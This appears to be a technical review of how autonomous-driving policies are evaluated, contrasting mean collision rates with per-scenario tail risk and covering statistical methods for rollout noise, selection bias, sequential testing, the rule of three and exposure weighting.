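| Hardest 10% | BC | 3.64% ± 0.31 | 5.79% ± 0.82 | 98% |
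| Hardest 10% | MGAIL | 2.45% ± 0.35 | 4.21% ± 0.95 | 97% |
| Hardest 10% | SAC | 5.60% ± 0.86 | 4.33% ± 0.47 | 71% |
| Hardest 10% | BC-SAC | 2.81% ± 0.26 | 2.59% ± 0.31 | 88% |

The ± values are standard deviations across the three seeds. Lu and colleagues focus on the models trained on the hardest 10% of segments, because most results were best with that training set. Among these models, BC-SAC has 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest 1%, a result the abstract emphasizes, although MGAIL looks safer on the general test set.

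MGAIL's lead on the general set is only 0.36 points, about the size of the variation between seeds, so it could be due to chance. The reversal is clearer among models trained on all the data, where MGAIL leads by 0.87 points on the general set, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, and trails by 3.56 on the hardest 1%. The largest reversal is between pure imitation (BC) and pure reinforcement learning (SAC). BC leads SAC by 2.31 points on the general set and trails it by 4.45 on the hardest 1%, although SAC covers much less distance.

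The choice of training data can also reverse a ranking. When MGAIL was trained on only the hardest 1% of segments instead of all of them, its failure rate on the hardest test segments fell from 7.28% to 4.24%, but its rate on the general test set rose from 2.48% to 3.79%. With that training data, BC-SAC did slightly better than MGAIL on both test sets, so the ranking of those two methods no longer depended on the test set.

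Fewer failures on the hardest 1% may barely change the total. Suppose a car meets a million segments and the two test sets describe the same driving. The models trained on the hardest 10% would then have the following numbers of failures:

| | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 10,000 segments | 421 | 259 |
| Other 990,000 segments | 24,079 | 27,841 |
| All segments | 24,500 | 28,100 |

BC-SAC has 162 fewer failures than MGAIL in the hardest segments but about 3,800 more elsewhere. On these figures, MGAIL is the better choice if every failure counts equally. MGAIL's failures are also far less concentrated than Model B's crashes. The hardest 1% of scenarios account for less than 2% of MGAIL's failures, compared with 60% of Model B's crashes in its worst 1%.

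### Why the Waymo reversal is uncertain

The general and difficulty test sets probably don't cover the same kind of driving, because Lu and colleagues took the difficulty sets from recordings made at a different time. BC-SAC fails in 2.81% of the general set but only 1.76% of the hardest half of segments. If the general set were split evenly between segments like these and easier ones, BC-SAC would have to fail in 3.86% of the easier segments, more than twice its rate in the harder ones. Either the recordings differ in some other way, or BC-SAC fails more often in traffic that the difficulty model scores as easy.

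Replayed traffic could cause that kind of problem, because replayed cars don't brake for a slower car and BC-SAC covers less distance than MGAIL. Lu and colleagues sampled failures from the hardest 1% and 10% and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of failure | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something at the side | 16 | 8 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Strayed into another lane and collided | 0 | 7 |
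| Ran a red light and collided | 2 | 1 |
| A replayed road user hit the car after it departed from the recording | 6 | 15 |

Without the failures in the last row, the rates on the hardest 1% would be roughly 3.6% for MGAIL and 1.6% for BC-SAC, a wider gap than before. If the same proportions held on the general set, the rates there would be about 2.1% and 1.8%, and BC-SAC would have the lower rate on both sets. The proportions may well differ in easier traffic, but MGAIL's lead on the general set could depend on collisions that real drivers would have avoided. The rates also include departures from the road, which made up a fifth of MGAIL's failures in the table's sample.

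The results also don't show the tail of per-trajectory rates. BC-SAC's 2.59% on the hardest 1% could mean a 2.59% risk in each of the 1,200 segments, or certain failure in 31 of them and none in the rest. The difficulty scores are also based on other planners' problems, so the hardest 1% may not be the segments where BC-SAC does worst. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) points out that a model's failures move into rarer situations as it improves, which makes any fixed set of hard scenarios less useful over time. Its method keeps adapting the simulated traffic to the model's current weaknesses.

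### Training mostly on difficult scenarios

The difficulty model came from an earlier Waymo project, described in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took simulations that Waymo already ran to find faults in planners under development, and collected 5,600 segments in which a planner caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it didn't. One network turns two overhead images of a segment, showing the car's path and its surroundings, into a list of numbers. Another network uses those numbers to predict whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss.

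Most driving was easy. In about half of a random sample, Waymo's car was the only thing moving. Bronstein and colleagues therefore used MGAIL combined with behaviour cloning to train models on different mixes of easy and difficult segments. Each mix used a tenth of the available data, and they trained each model from ten seeds. In the table, "failures" include collisions, leaving the road and leaving the planned route, and the ± figures are standard errors.

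| Training mix | Share of training from the most difficult tenth | Collisions | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10% | 1.50% ± 0.09 | 3.28% ± 0.13 |
| Gradually more difficult | Rises from 10% to about 35% | 1.25% ± 0.04 | 2.92% ± 0.11 |
| Mostly difficult | 57% | 1.17% ± 0.08 | 3.07% ± 0.17 |
| Only the most difficult tenth | 100% | 1.23% ± 0.09 | 3.10% ± 0.10 |
| Only the easiest tenth | 0% | 4.15% ± 0.11 | 5.91% ± 0.13 |

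The gradual mix had the lowest overall failure rate. The two mixes with more difficult training data had much lower rates of both collisions and failures on the most difficult 10% and 1% of test segments. On easy segments, they did no better than the random sample or did worse, especially at staying on the road and on the route.

This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks, because the gradual mix leads the other two by less than 0.2 points overall, about one standard error of the difference. There is no sign of a reversal for collisions alone, where the three averages are practically equal and the "mostly difficult" mix has the lowest. What a researcher counts as a failure therefore affects whether the mean and the tail disagree.

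To check whether replayed traffic had distorted their results, Bronstein and colleagues also retested two of the mixes in busier segments, with a learned model driving some of the other cars. The collision rate barely changed, from 1.50% to 1.47% for the random sample and from 1.17% to 1.16% for the mostly difficult mix. This is more reassuring for models that imitate human driving than for BC-SAC, which departs further from the recordings.

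They ran each of 20,000 general test segments 16 times for each of the ten seeds, for a total of 3.2 million rollouts per training mix. These were enough to plot how collision rates vary across segments, but the paper reports averages instead.

Emphasizing difficult scenarios in training can also increase collisions. *SCORP* (2026) presents a planner that coordinates several cars and is refined with reinforcement learning after its initial training. When the reinforcement learning used only scenes with low scores, the rates of collisions and road departures rose substantially, while average speed increased only slightly. A balanced mix of scenes worked better.

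### Studies that plot the spread of collision rates

Very few density plots, if any, compare training methods by their per-trajectory collision rates. The nearest equivalent is the set of cumulative curves that Yu and colleagues plotted in their 2018 study of left turns at 73 intersections. But they compared two ways of estimating risk, with and without hidden vehicles, and used the same hand-written planner for both.

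In Yu and colleagues' study, the same method looked safer at the median and in the tail. Allowing for hidden vehicles cut the median collision rate 3.7-fold, or by 4 percentage points, and the 95th percentile 4.8-fold, or by 10 points. A test at one artificial intersection with straight roads gave a 4.1-fold reduction, so a researcher with only that result would have chosen the same method but underestimated how much it helps at the worst junctions. Yu and colleagues also suggest using the separate rates to plan routes that avoid those junctions.

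Cornelisse and colleagues plotted the share of cars that collide in each scene, but for only one training method. In 896 of their 10,000 test scenes, at least one car collided, left the road or missed its goal, and nearly all of these scenes had a single failure. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. The plot shows this method's tail, but not whether another method's tail would be lighter.

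Zhang, Das and colleagues (2025) looked at the spread between training runs in *Learning Nash Equilibrial Hamiltonian for Two-Player Collision-Avoiding Interactions*. They trained three kinds of model 20 times each to steer two cars through an intersection without signals. They conjecture that when models have similar average prediction errors, those whose errors vary more will cause more collisions. If so, average error is a poor guide to safety.

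### Agreement and disagreement in recent studies

In several recent papers, the same method did better in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. *CurricuVLM* (2025) trains a model by reinforcement learning on scenarios chosen to target the model's current weaknesses. The model crashed less often than models trained with four imitation methods, in both regular and safety-critical scenarios. In *MindDrive* (2025), reinforcement learning gave a driving score 5.3 points higher than imitation on the routes used for practice and 1.1 points higher on the others. It helped in most types of scenario but made driving worse on some routes, which the paper attributes to training that depended entirely on the reward.

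Training methods sometimes differ in collision rate only on dangerous scenes. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) creates dangerous scenes that target a particular planner's weaknesses, then trains the planner on them. This training did not change the SparseDrive planner's collision rate on ordinary recordings, but lowered it from 28.0% to 12.2% on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test made up of near-crashes. On the same test, the DiffusionDrive planner's rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training on dangerous scenes that did not target either planner lowered SparseDrive's rate to 19.1% but did not help DiffusionDrive, whose rate was 38.8%.

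An average over dangerous scenarios can hide opposite changes in different types of collision. *CriticalScenes* (2026) also trains planners on generated scenes and tests them on NeuroNCAP. The overall collision rate of the planner UniAD fell slightly, from 66.7% to 65.2%, because it hit fewer stationary objects, but its frontal and side collisions became slightly more common. SparseDrive's rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, with improvements in all three categories. Its starting rate is almost twice the 28.0% in the other paper, so these rates are only comparable within a paper.

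*Lao Siji* (2026) is closer to the case of A and B. It adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tests changes to individual parts of the training. Four of the changes made no detectable difference to the average score, but each added between 3 and 18 scenes in which the car scored zero through its own fault. Of the four, longer training on recorded driving added the most such scenes, yet the model's planned paths were closer to the recorded ones than those of any similar model, so a researcher who looked only at path error would have picked the version with the most at-fault zeros.

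Rankings can also change when crashes differ in severity. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three methods on simulated routes.

| Method | Collisions per episode | Average speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 0.13 | 4.59 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 0.69 km/h |
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.53 | 3.91 km/h |

VLM-RL has the fewest collisions, but its average impact speed is nearly seven times DriveVLM-RL's, because DriveVLM-RL has usually almost stopped before contact. Even the highest average impact speed is about walking pace, so the difference in harm may be small. These figures also don't show whether either method crashes repeatedly in the same scenarios.

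For robots, the best example is still Tetteh and Fleming's navigation task, where the method with the lowest average safety cost had a heavier tail than three of the others.

### Cases where the test design decides the answer

The way researchers select difficult scenarios can create or rule out a reversal. Suppose they run model B once on each of 1,000 scenarios and keep the ten or so in which it crashes. If they run B again on those ten, it will crash in only about four, because some of the original crashes were due to chance. A new model with the same crash rates as B would also crash in about four, so it would look 60% safer than B on these "hard scenarios".

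*CoIRL-AD* (2025) avoids this bias when comparing a model trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning to an older model. Its set of difficult scenes contains all 124 scenes in which either model had a collision. But this design can't reveal a reversal in ranking, because neither model had collisions in the scenes left out. Whichever model has fewer collisions in the 124 scenes must also have fewer in the full set. To find out whether the tail changes the ranking, researchers have to define the tail using separate rollouts or a difficulty score fixed beforehand.

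Other studies guarantee a reversal by building it into the task. *Return Capping* (2025) includes a maze where the shortest path passes a guard who sometimes imposes a heavy penalty. The researchers set the penalty so that the short path is best on average and a longer one has the better CVaR. Like the tasks in *Beyond Expected Values*, the maze can't show how often real driving presents such a choice. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses more realistic traffic and trains a model to limit risk at intersections, but compares it with other methods by mean collision rate.

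*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses a similar artificial task to show how a tail measure can fail. A car can take a longer, safe route or a short one that has a lower average cost but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. A model that optimizes CVaR chooses the safe route once it knows the crash probability. But if its training data happen to contain no crashes on the short route, it estimates the probability as zero and takes that route. The paper's method considers a range of plausible crash probabilities instead of a single estimate, and it never crashed, however little data it had.

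## Whether an observed tail is real or an effect of too few runs

Per-trajectory collision rates usually look more spread out than they really are because each one is estimated from a limited number of rollouts. A model that is equally safe everywhere can therefore seem to have a tail. With only one rollout per scenario, however, a real tail can't be detected from the results.

### How chance imitates a tail

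Suppose a model has a true collision rate of 0.5% on every scenario, and a tester runs each scenario 20 times. The binomial distribution gives the chance of exactly $k$ crashes in $n$ rollouts of a scenario whose true rate is $p$:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k} .$$

About 90.5% of the scenarios have no crash, 9.1% have one and 0.4% have more. One crash in 20 runs is a measured rate of 5%, so the plot shows 9% of scenarios at 5%. The measured CVaR over the worst 10% of scenarios is 5%, ten times the true value of 0.5%. The plot looks much like Model A's true distribution, which has 10% of scenarios at 5.5% and the rest at 0.5%.

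The table gives the average result across 1,000 test scenarios. Model B has a collision rate of 60.4% on ten of them and 0.4% on the other 990.

| Crashes in 20 rollouts | 0.5% on every scenario | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 905 scenarios | 846 | 914 |
| One | 91 | 119 | 73 |
| Two to four | 4 | 34 | 3 |
| Five or more | 0 | Fewer than 1 | 10 |

B's tail is clearly real. Its ten hard scenarios have about 12 crashes each, while the chance of an easy scenario having five or more is less than 1 in 60 million. A's tail is also real, but 20 rollouts per scenario are too few to separate its hard scenarios reliably from its easy ones. About a third of the hard scenarios have no crashes. Of the scenarios with at least one crash, 86 are easy and only 68 are hard, so an engineer who treated them all as weak spots would be wrong more than half the time.

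Extra rollouts reduce this noise slowly. For a true rate of 0.5%, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.6 percentage points with 20 rollouts and 0.2 with 1,000. Even if 1,000 scenarios with this same true rate were each run 1,000 times, the highest measured rate would typically be about 1.3%.

### What one or two rollouts can reveal

If a tester draws scenarios at random and runs each one once, each run has a 1% chance of ending in a crash for both A and B. No analysis of the results can tell A from B, however many scenarios the test includes.

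Two rollouts per scenario are enough to separate A from B. A scenario with rate $p$ has a crash in both rollouts with probability $p^2$, so the share of scenarios with two crashes is the average of $p^2$:

$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 0.005^2 + 0.1 \times 0.055^2 = 0.03\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.99 \times 0.004^2 + 0.01 \times 0.604^2 = 0.37\% .$$

If 10,000 scenarios were each run twice, A would crash both times in about 3 of them and B in about 37. A model with a 1% collision rate in every scenario would crash both times in about 1 scenario on average, but about 8% of the time it would do so in 3 or more. This test therefore could not reliably show that A has a tail.

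Two rollouts also give little information about the shape of a tail. Two more hypothetical models, D and E, could have the same mean as B and the same average of $p^2$.

| | Collision rates | Two crashes in two rollouts, per 10,000 scenarios | Three crashes in three rollouts, per 10,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60.4% on 1% of scenarios, 0.4% elsewhere | 37 | 22 |
| D | 36.6% on 2.7% of scenarios, zero elsewhere | 37 | 13 |
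| E | 100% on 0.36% of scenarios, 0.64% elsewhere | 37 | 36 |

With two rollouts per scenario, models B, D and E are as hard to distinguish as A and B are with one, even though CVaR over the worst 1% of scenarios is 60.4% for B and about 37% for D and E. A third rollout per scenario makes it possible to distinguish them.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove the general rule in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. The binomial formula for $n$ rollouts is a polynomial in $p$ whose highest power is $p^n$. Its average over all scenarios therefore depends only on the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^n$, which are the first $n$ moments of the distribution. Two models with the same first $n$ moments produce the same distribution of collision counts in any test with $n$ rollouts per scenario.

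Repeated attempts have exposed unreliability in language models too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

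A drop like this doesn't show that the errors are concentrated in a few questions. A model with a 97% chance of answering any given question correctly would get it right four times in a row only 89% of the time. For collisions, a score that requires several clean runs can favour the model with the heavier tail. A gets through four rollouts of a scenario without a crash 96.2% of the time and B 97.5%, because B's crashes mostly happen in the same scenarios, and one crash is enough to fail a scenario. To detect a tail, a tester should count the scenarios with repeated crashes.

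### Recovering the true distribution

A large number of scenarios can partly make up for a small number of rollouts. Tian and colleagues give the example of many coins, each flipped twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once each way, the measured rates of heads are 100%, 0% and 50%. Yet nearly all the coins must be fair, because biased coins would have produced more matching pairs.

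Their method begins by estimating the moments. If scenario $i$ has $k_i$ crashes in $n$ rollouts, the estimate of the $m$th moment is

$$\hat\mu_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \binom{k_i}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m} .$$

For $m = 2$, the estimate is the share of all pairs of rollouts of the same scenario in which both crashed. It is correct on average, whereas the average of the squared measured rates is too high. A computer then searches for a distribution of rates between 0 and 100% whose moments best match the estimates.

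The first two moments are enough to check whether the rates vary at all. Take the model with a 0.5% rate everywhere, and suppose that 905 scenarios have no crash, 91 have one and four have two. The mean is 99 crashes in 20,000 rollouts, or 0.495%. Each scenario has 190 pairs of rollouts, and the four scenarios with two crashes have one crashing pair each, so

$$\hat\mu_2 = \frac{4}{1{,}000 \times 190} = 0.000021, \qquad \hat\mu_2 - \hat\mu_1^2 = 0.000021 - 0.000025 < 0 .$$

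A true variance can't be negative, so the best estimate is zero. The measured rates have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, all of it noise. For A, typical counts give a standard deviation of 2.6 points before the correction and 1.4 after, close to the true value of 1.5.

Tian and colleagues measure the error of a recovered distribution by the area between its cumulative curve and the true one. The error of the raw measured rates can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, no matter how many scenarios there are. With enough scenarios, the error of their method shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. No method can achieve a faster rate for every distribution, because every method has an expected error above $1/(4n)$ on some distribution. The proof uses two distributions that have the same first $n$ moments but are more than $1/(2n)$ apart. Since both produce data with the same distribution, any method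 must be wrong by at least half that distance on average over the two.

These limits apply to rates anywhere between 0 and 100%, so they are of little use for collision rates near zero. With 20 rollouts, $1/(4n)$ is 1.25 percentage points, which is larger than the one-point error from assuming that A never crashes. The method's guaranteed accuracy is looser, at $\pi/n$, or 16 points, plus a term that grows with $3^n$ and shrinks only with the square root of the number of scenarios.

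The method did much better on real data than its guarantee requires. For 25,156 scheduled flights, Tian and colleagues estimated how the probability of leaving at least 15 minutes late varies between flights. With only six or ten records per flight, they closely reproduced the distribution obtained from at least 50 records per flight. They also analysed the sexes of puppies in large litters, where chance alone makes some litters mostly male. They found no sign that the underlying probability of a male differs between litters, so the litters are a real-world analogue of a model with no tail.

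Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, study another way to recover the distribution. It considers every possible distribution $Q$ of true rates and selects the one that makes the observed counts most probable:

$$\hat P = \arg\max_{Q} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \int_0^1 \binom{n}{k_i} x^{k_i} (1-x)^{n-k_i}\, dQ(x) .$$

Moment matching stops working when $n$ exceeds a certain multiple of $\log N$, because the data no longer determine the higher moments accurately. Maximum likelihood is as accurate as moment matching below that point, and its error keeps falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log N}$ for a range of $n$ above it.

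For model A, this approach clearly shows that a tail exists. With 1,000 scenarios and 20 rollouts each, typical collision counts are billions of times as probable under A's true distribution as under a 1% collision rate in every scenario.

The size of the tail is much less certain. Vinayak and colleagues point out that many distributions can fit the same counts equally well, and others may fit almost as well. For example, a beta distribution (a smooth curve between 0 and 1) with the same mean and standard deviation as A's rates would produce, on average, 847 scenarios with no crash, 118 with one and 35 with more, compared with 846, 119 and 34 for A. A test of this size can't show which distribution is right, even though the worst 1% of scenarios have an average rate of about 9% under the beta distribution and 5.5% under A's.

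A tester who assumes a particular family of curves gets a single answer, but that answer depends on the assumption wherever the data don't settle the question. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions by maximum likelihood. They tested this method on language models that had attempted each question 80 times, using five attempts per question to estimate two scores that depend on 60 attempts. One of these scores is the chance that all 60 attempts succeed.

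| Questions | Average error using measured rates | Average error using the fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 science questions | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Sets of 30 competition mathematics problems | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |

Direct calculation without a fitted curve was more accurate when there were at least as many attempts as the score required, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it in that case. Having few questions also leaves the estimates uncertain. On one set of 30 problems with five attempts each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. A driving test with few scenarios would probably have wide intervals too, and the beta assumption would need its own check there, because a smooth curve can miss a small group of scenarios with near-certain crashes.

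### When every rollout is the same

All these methods need rollouts that can differ. A deterministic model in replayed traffic produces the same rollout every time, so there is no noise between rollouts to correct, but also no way to tell a near miss from a comfortable pass.

The tester can create variation by changing the start slightly, for example the car's initial speed or position. The per-trajectory rate is then the share of these altered starts that end in a crash, and it depends on the size of the changes. Suppose a model passes a parked van safely at the recorded speed but hits it if the car starts more than 4% faster. If the tester varies the speed evenly within 5% of the recorded value, the collision rate is 10%. Widening the range to 10% raises the rate to 30%. A paper that reports such rates therefore has to state the range, which should reflect real variation in traffic or errors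 in the recording.

Small changes in how a task starts can greatly change the failure rate. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot models in conventional simulators to check whether learned simulators reproduce the models' failures. In one task, a robot arm succeeded in all ten runs with a bottle turned by 60 degrees and in none with it turned by 80. In another, moving a cup's starting position by four centimetres had the same effect. A test that includes only one start from each such task could therefore find no failures or only failures, depending on the start chosen.

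### Rollouts, scenarios and training seeds

A comparison of training methods involves chance at a third level besides rollouts and scenarios, because each training seed yields a different model. If a tester runs models from $S$ training seeds on the same $N$ scenarios, with $n$ rollouts each, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{both}}}{SN} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{SNn} .$$

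The first term reflects differences between seeds in average safety, and the second reflects differences in difficulty that all the models share. The third covers scenarios that are hard for the model from one seed but not another. More rollouts reduce only the last term. They also cannot correct a test whose mix of situations is unrepresentative, as Milletarì and Kundu note.

For tails, the third term deserves the most attention. Suppose ten training seeds each produce a model like B, but each model crashes in a different ten of the 1,000 scenarios. If the researcher pools the rollouts from all ten models, 100 scenarios have a rate of

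$$\frac{60.4\% + 9 \times 0.4\%}{10} = 6.4\% ,$$

and the other 900 have a rate of 0.4%. The pooled distribution resembles A's, although every one of the models has B's tail. Since a car runs only one of these models, the researcher should calculate the distribution separately for each seed and then compare the results. If all ten models fail in the same ten scenarios, the likely cause is the method or the training data.

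To separate the levels, a study must control the random numbers. Zhang and colleagues use one seed to choose the scene, another for the robot model's randomness and a third for the learned simulator. To measure the noise, they also ran two sets of 50 runs per task in a conventional simulator, with the same robot models and scenes. The share of runs that ended in a given type of failure differed between the two sets by about six percentage points on average. The learned simulators differed from the conventional one by 16 to 34 points, so chance could not explain most of that gap.

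### Why the worst scenarios look better when retested

The scenarios with the highest measured collision rates usually have lower rates in a second test, because bad luck was part of the first result. B likewise crashes less often when rerun on the scenarios where it crashed once. In the table, a tester runs 20 rollouts of each of 1,000 scenarios, then reruns the worst ones.

| | 0.5% on every scenario, worst 10% | Model A, worst 10% | Model B, worst 1% |
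|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate in the first test | 5.0% | 7.3% | 60% |
| Average rate of the same scenarios in a second test | 0.5% | 3.0% | 60% |
| True CVaR | 0.5% | 5.5% | 60.4% |

A's rate more than halves although the model has not changed. B's rate stays at 60% because 20 rollouts are enough to identify its hard scenarios.

The second test gives an unbiased estimate for the scenarios the tester picked, but it underestimates A's CVaR. About half of the picked scenarios are easy ones where A was unlucky, and half of A's hard scenarios are missing because A was lucky in them. The first test's estimate is too high on average and the second's is too low, so together they give a rough range for the tail risk on the full set of scenarios. Adding the new rollouts to the old ones for only the worst scenarios would not remove the bias, because the unlucky results that led to their selection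 would still count.

*WorldFailBench* used separate runs to select and measure differences in success rates. To find small scene changes that sharply affect a robot's success, Zhang and colleagues ran ten rollouts under each condition and looked for neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. With so few runs, two conditions that both have a true success rate of 50% would appear to differ by that much about 26% of the time. They therefore fixed a list of 60 pairs for each of two simulators, discarded the original results and ran every condition ten more times with new random seeds. They kept every pair, even if the new difference was smaller or reversed.

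Most of the differences appeared in both of two batches of runs made after the list was fixed. The same condition was better in both batches for 95% to 100% of pairs in one simulator and 85% to 95% in the other, depending on whether an object's position, angle or size had changed.

### Stopping a test early

Deciding when to stop testing based on the results so far can also create false differences. If a researcher runs an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, two equally safe models will appear different about 19% of the time.

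Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a test called N-SCORE that remains valid if the tester checks after every run. It keeps a running measure of evidence, $X$, which starts at 1. To test whether a new driving model is safer than an old one, let $c$ be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. After each pair of rollouts,

$$X_{j+1} = X_j\left[1 + \xi_j\,(c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}})\right] .$$

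The weight $\xi_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and the test sets it using only earlier results. The tester stops and declares the new model safer when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If the new model is no safer, $X$ does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

With a fixed weight of 0.5, $X$ is multiplied by 1.5 when only the old model crashes, by 0.5 when only the new one does, and otherwise stays the same. In the earlier example of 200 difficult scenarios, only the old model crashed in 12 and only the new one in 2, so $X$ ends at $1.5^{12} \times 0.5^2 \approx 32$ and the tester could have stopped by then. N-SCORE adjusts the weight as results come in to reach a decision sooner.

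Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to existing results for two robot models on ten tasks, scoring how much of each task the robot completed. It needed 286 of the 500 runs on real robots and 598 of the 2,000 in simulation. A version of the test that scored only success or failure needed 388 and 1,488, respectively. The guarantee depends on the runs being independent and the conditions staying the same, so a tester who runs the easy scenarios first cannot rely on it.

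N-SCORE compares means, so a test that stops early may leave too few rollouts to draw conclusions about the tail. But it accepts any score between 0 and 1, so the tester could test for repeated crashes directly by running each model twice on every scenario and scoring 1 only if both rollouts crash. The mean of that score is the average of $p^2$, which is eleven times as high for B as for A. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the tester would typically need about 2,400 scenarios to conclude that B crashes repeatedly in the same scenarios more often than A.

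## What can be said about failures too rare for the test

With enough rollouts, a tester can learn how often a model crashes in each scenario of a test, but not how it behaves in situations the test leaves out. Suppose a model always crashes in one kind of situation, which makes up one in 10,000 of the situations it meets on the road. A random test of 1,000 scenarios has a 90% chance of including no example. If it includes none, even a plot without any noise would look the same as if the model didn't have the fault.

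### The rule of three

A clean test does limit how common such situations can be. Call a scenario bad if the model's collision rate on it is above a limit chosen beforehand, such as 10%, and let $s$ be the share of bad scenarios in the driving that the tester samples from. The chance that $n$ random scenarios include no bad one is $(1-s)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $s$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

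$$(1-s)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

By the rule of three, if a test of $n$ scenarios includes no bad ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of bad scenarios is about $3/n$. It takes 300 clean scenarios to put that limit below 1%, and 3,000 to put it below 0.1%. If the test includes one bad scenario, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

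Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. In a driving test, thoroughness depends on the number of rollouts. After 300 single rollouts without a crash, the mean collision rate is below 1%, but up to 1.7% of scenarios could still have a rate of 60%, because a single rollout in such a scenario has a 40% chance of ending without a crash. With 20 rollouts per scenario, a tester who flags every scenario with five or more crashes would almost never miss one of model B's hard scenarios.

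The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If 30 of the 300 scenarios are left turns, the test shows only that fewer than 10% of left turns are bad. The article also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a model with 300 clean scenarios has a limit ten times as high as one with 3,000 only because its test was shorter.

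Testing for very rare failures takes an impractical amount of driving. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company for which one at-fault crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need to drive 300 million miles without such a crash to be confident that its cars are worth deploying. That is more than Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by mid-2026.

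### Weighting scenarios by exposure

The limit of $3/n$ applies to the driving that the tester sampled from. Many test sets deliberately include extra difficult scenarios, so their results have to be reweighted before they describe real use. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the usual weight, which is how common a scenario is in use divided by how common it is in the test:

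$$v_i = \frac{\text{share of real driving}}{\text{share of the test set}}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,p_i, \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,p_i > x} v_i .$$

The last formula gives the reweighted share of scenarios with a collision rate above $x$, and the tester can use it to calculate any quantile or CVaR.

Suppose models A and B have run the same 1,000 scenarios, and B crashes 60.4% of the time on ten that are all easy for A. Those ten make up 1% of the test, but they may be rarer or more common on the road.

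| Share of real driving like B's hard scenarios | Mean, A | Mean, B | CVaR over the worst 5%, A | CVaR over the worst 5%, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00% | 0.46% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| 1%, as in the test | 1.00% | 1.00% | 5.5% | 12.4% |
| 3% | 0.99% | 2.20% | 5.5% | 36.4% |

B is safer on both measures at a share of 0.1%, and A is safer on both at 3%. Between about 0.4% and 1%, B has the lower mean but A has the lighter tail. All these results come from the same rollouts.

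The share of real driving that each situation makes up is often uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) builds an artificial test set that oversamples bad weather by a factor of 1.4 and night driving by 1.25, then compares it with a range of plausible real-world shares instead of a single estimate. A tester who knew only that B's hard situations make up between 0.1% and 3% of driving could not tell which model is safer.

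### What a set of rare events can show

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 driving segments that Waymo selected for rare events, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. The set is for end-to-end models, which plan a path directly from camera images. To find out how rare the events are, Xu and colleagues applied their automatic search to 6.39 million miles of recordings. It selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

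No weights can turn such a set into a sample of ordinary driving, because it contains none. The tester has to combine it with a second test. If a model crashed in 20% of the rare events and 0.1% of other situations, its mean collision rate would be

$$0.0003 \times 20\% + 0.9997 \times 0.1\% = 0.106\% .$$

The rare events contribute only 0.006 points of this. They make up at most 3% of the worst 1% of driving, so even a CVaR over that 1% would depend mostly on other scenarios.

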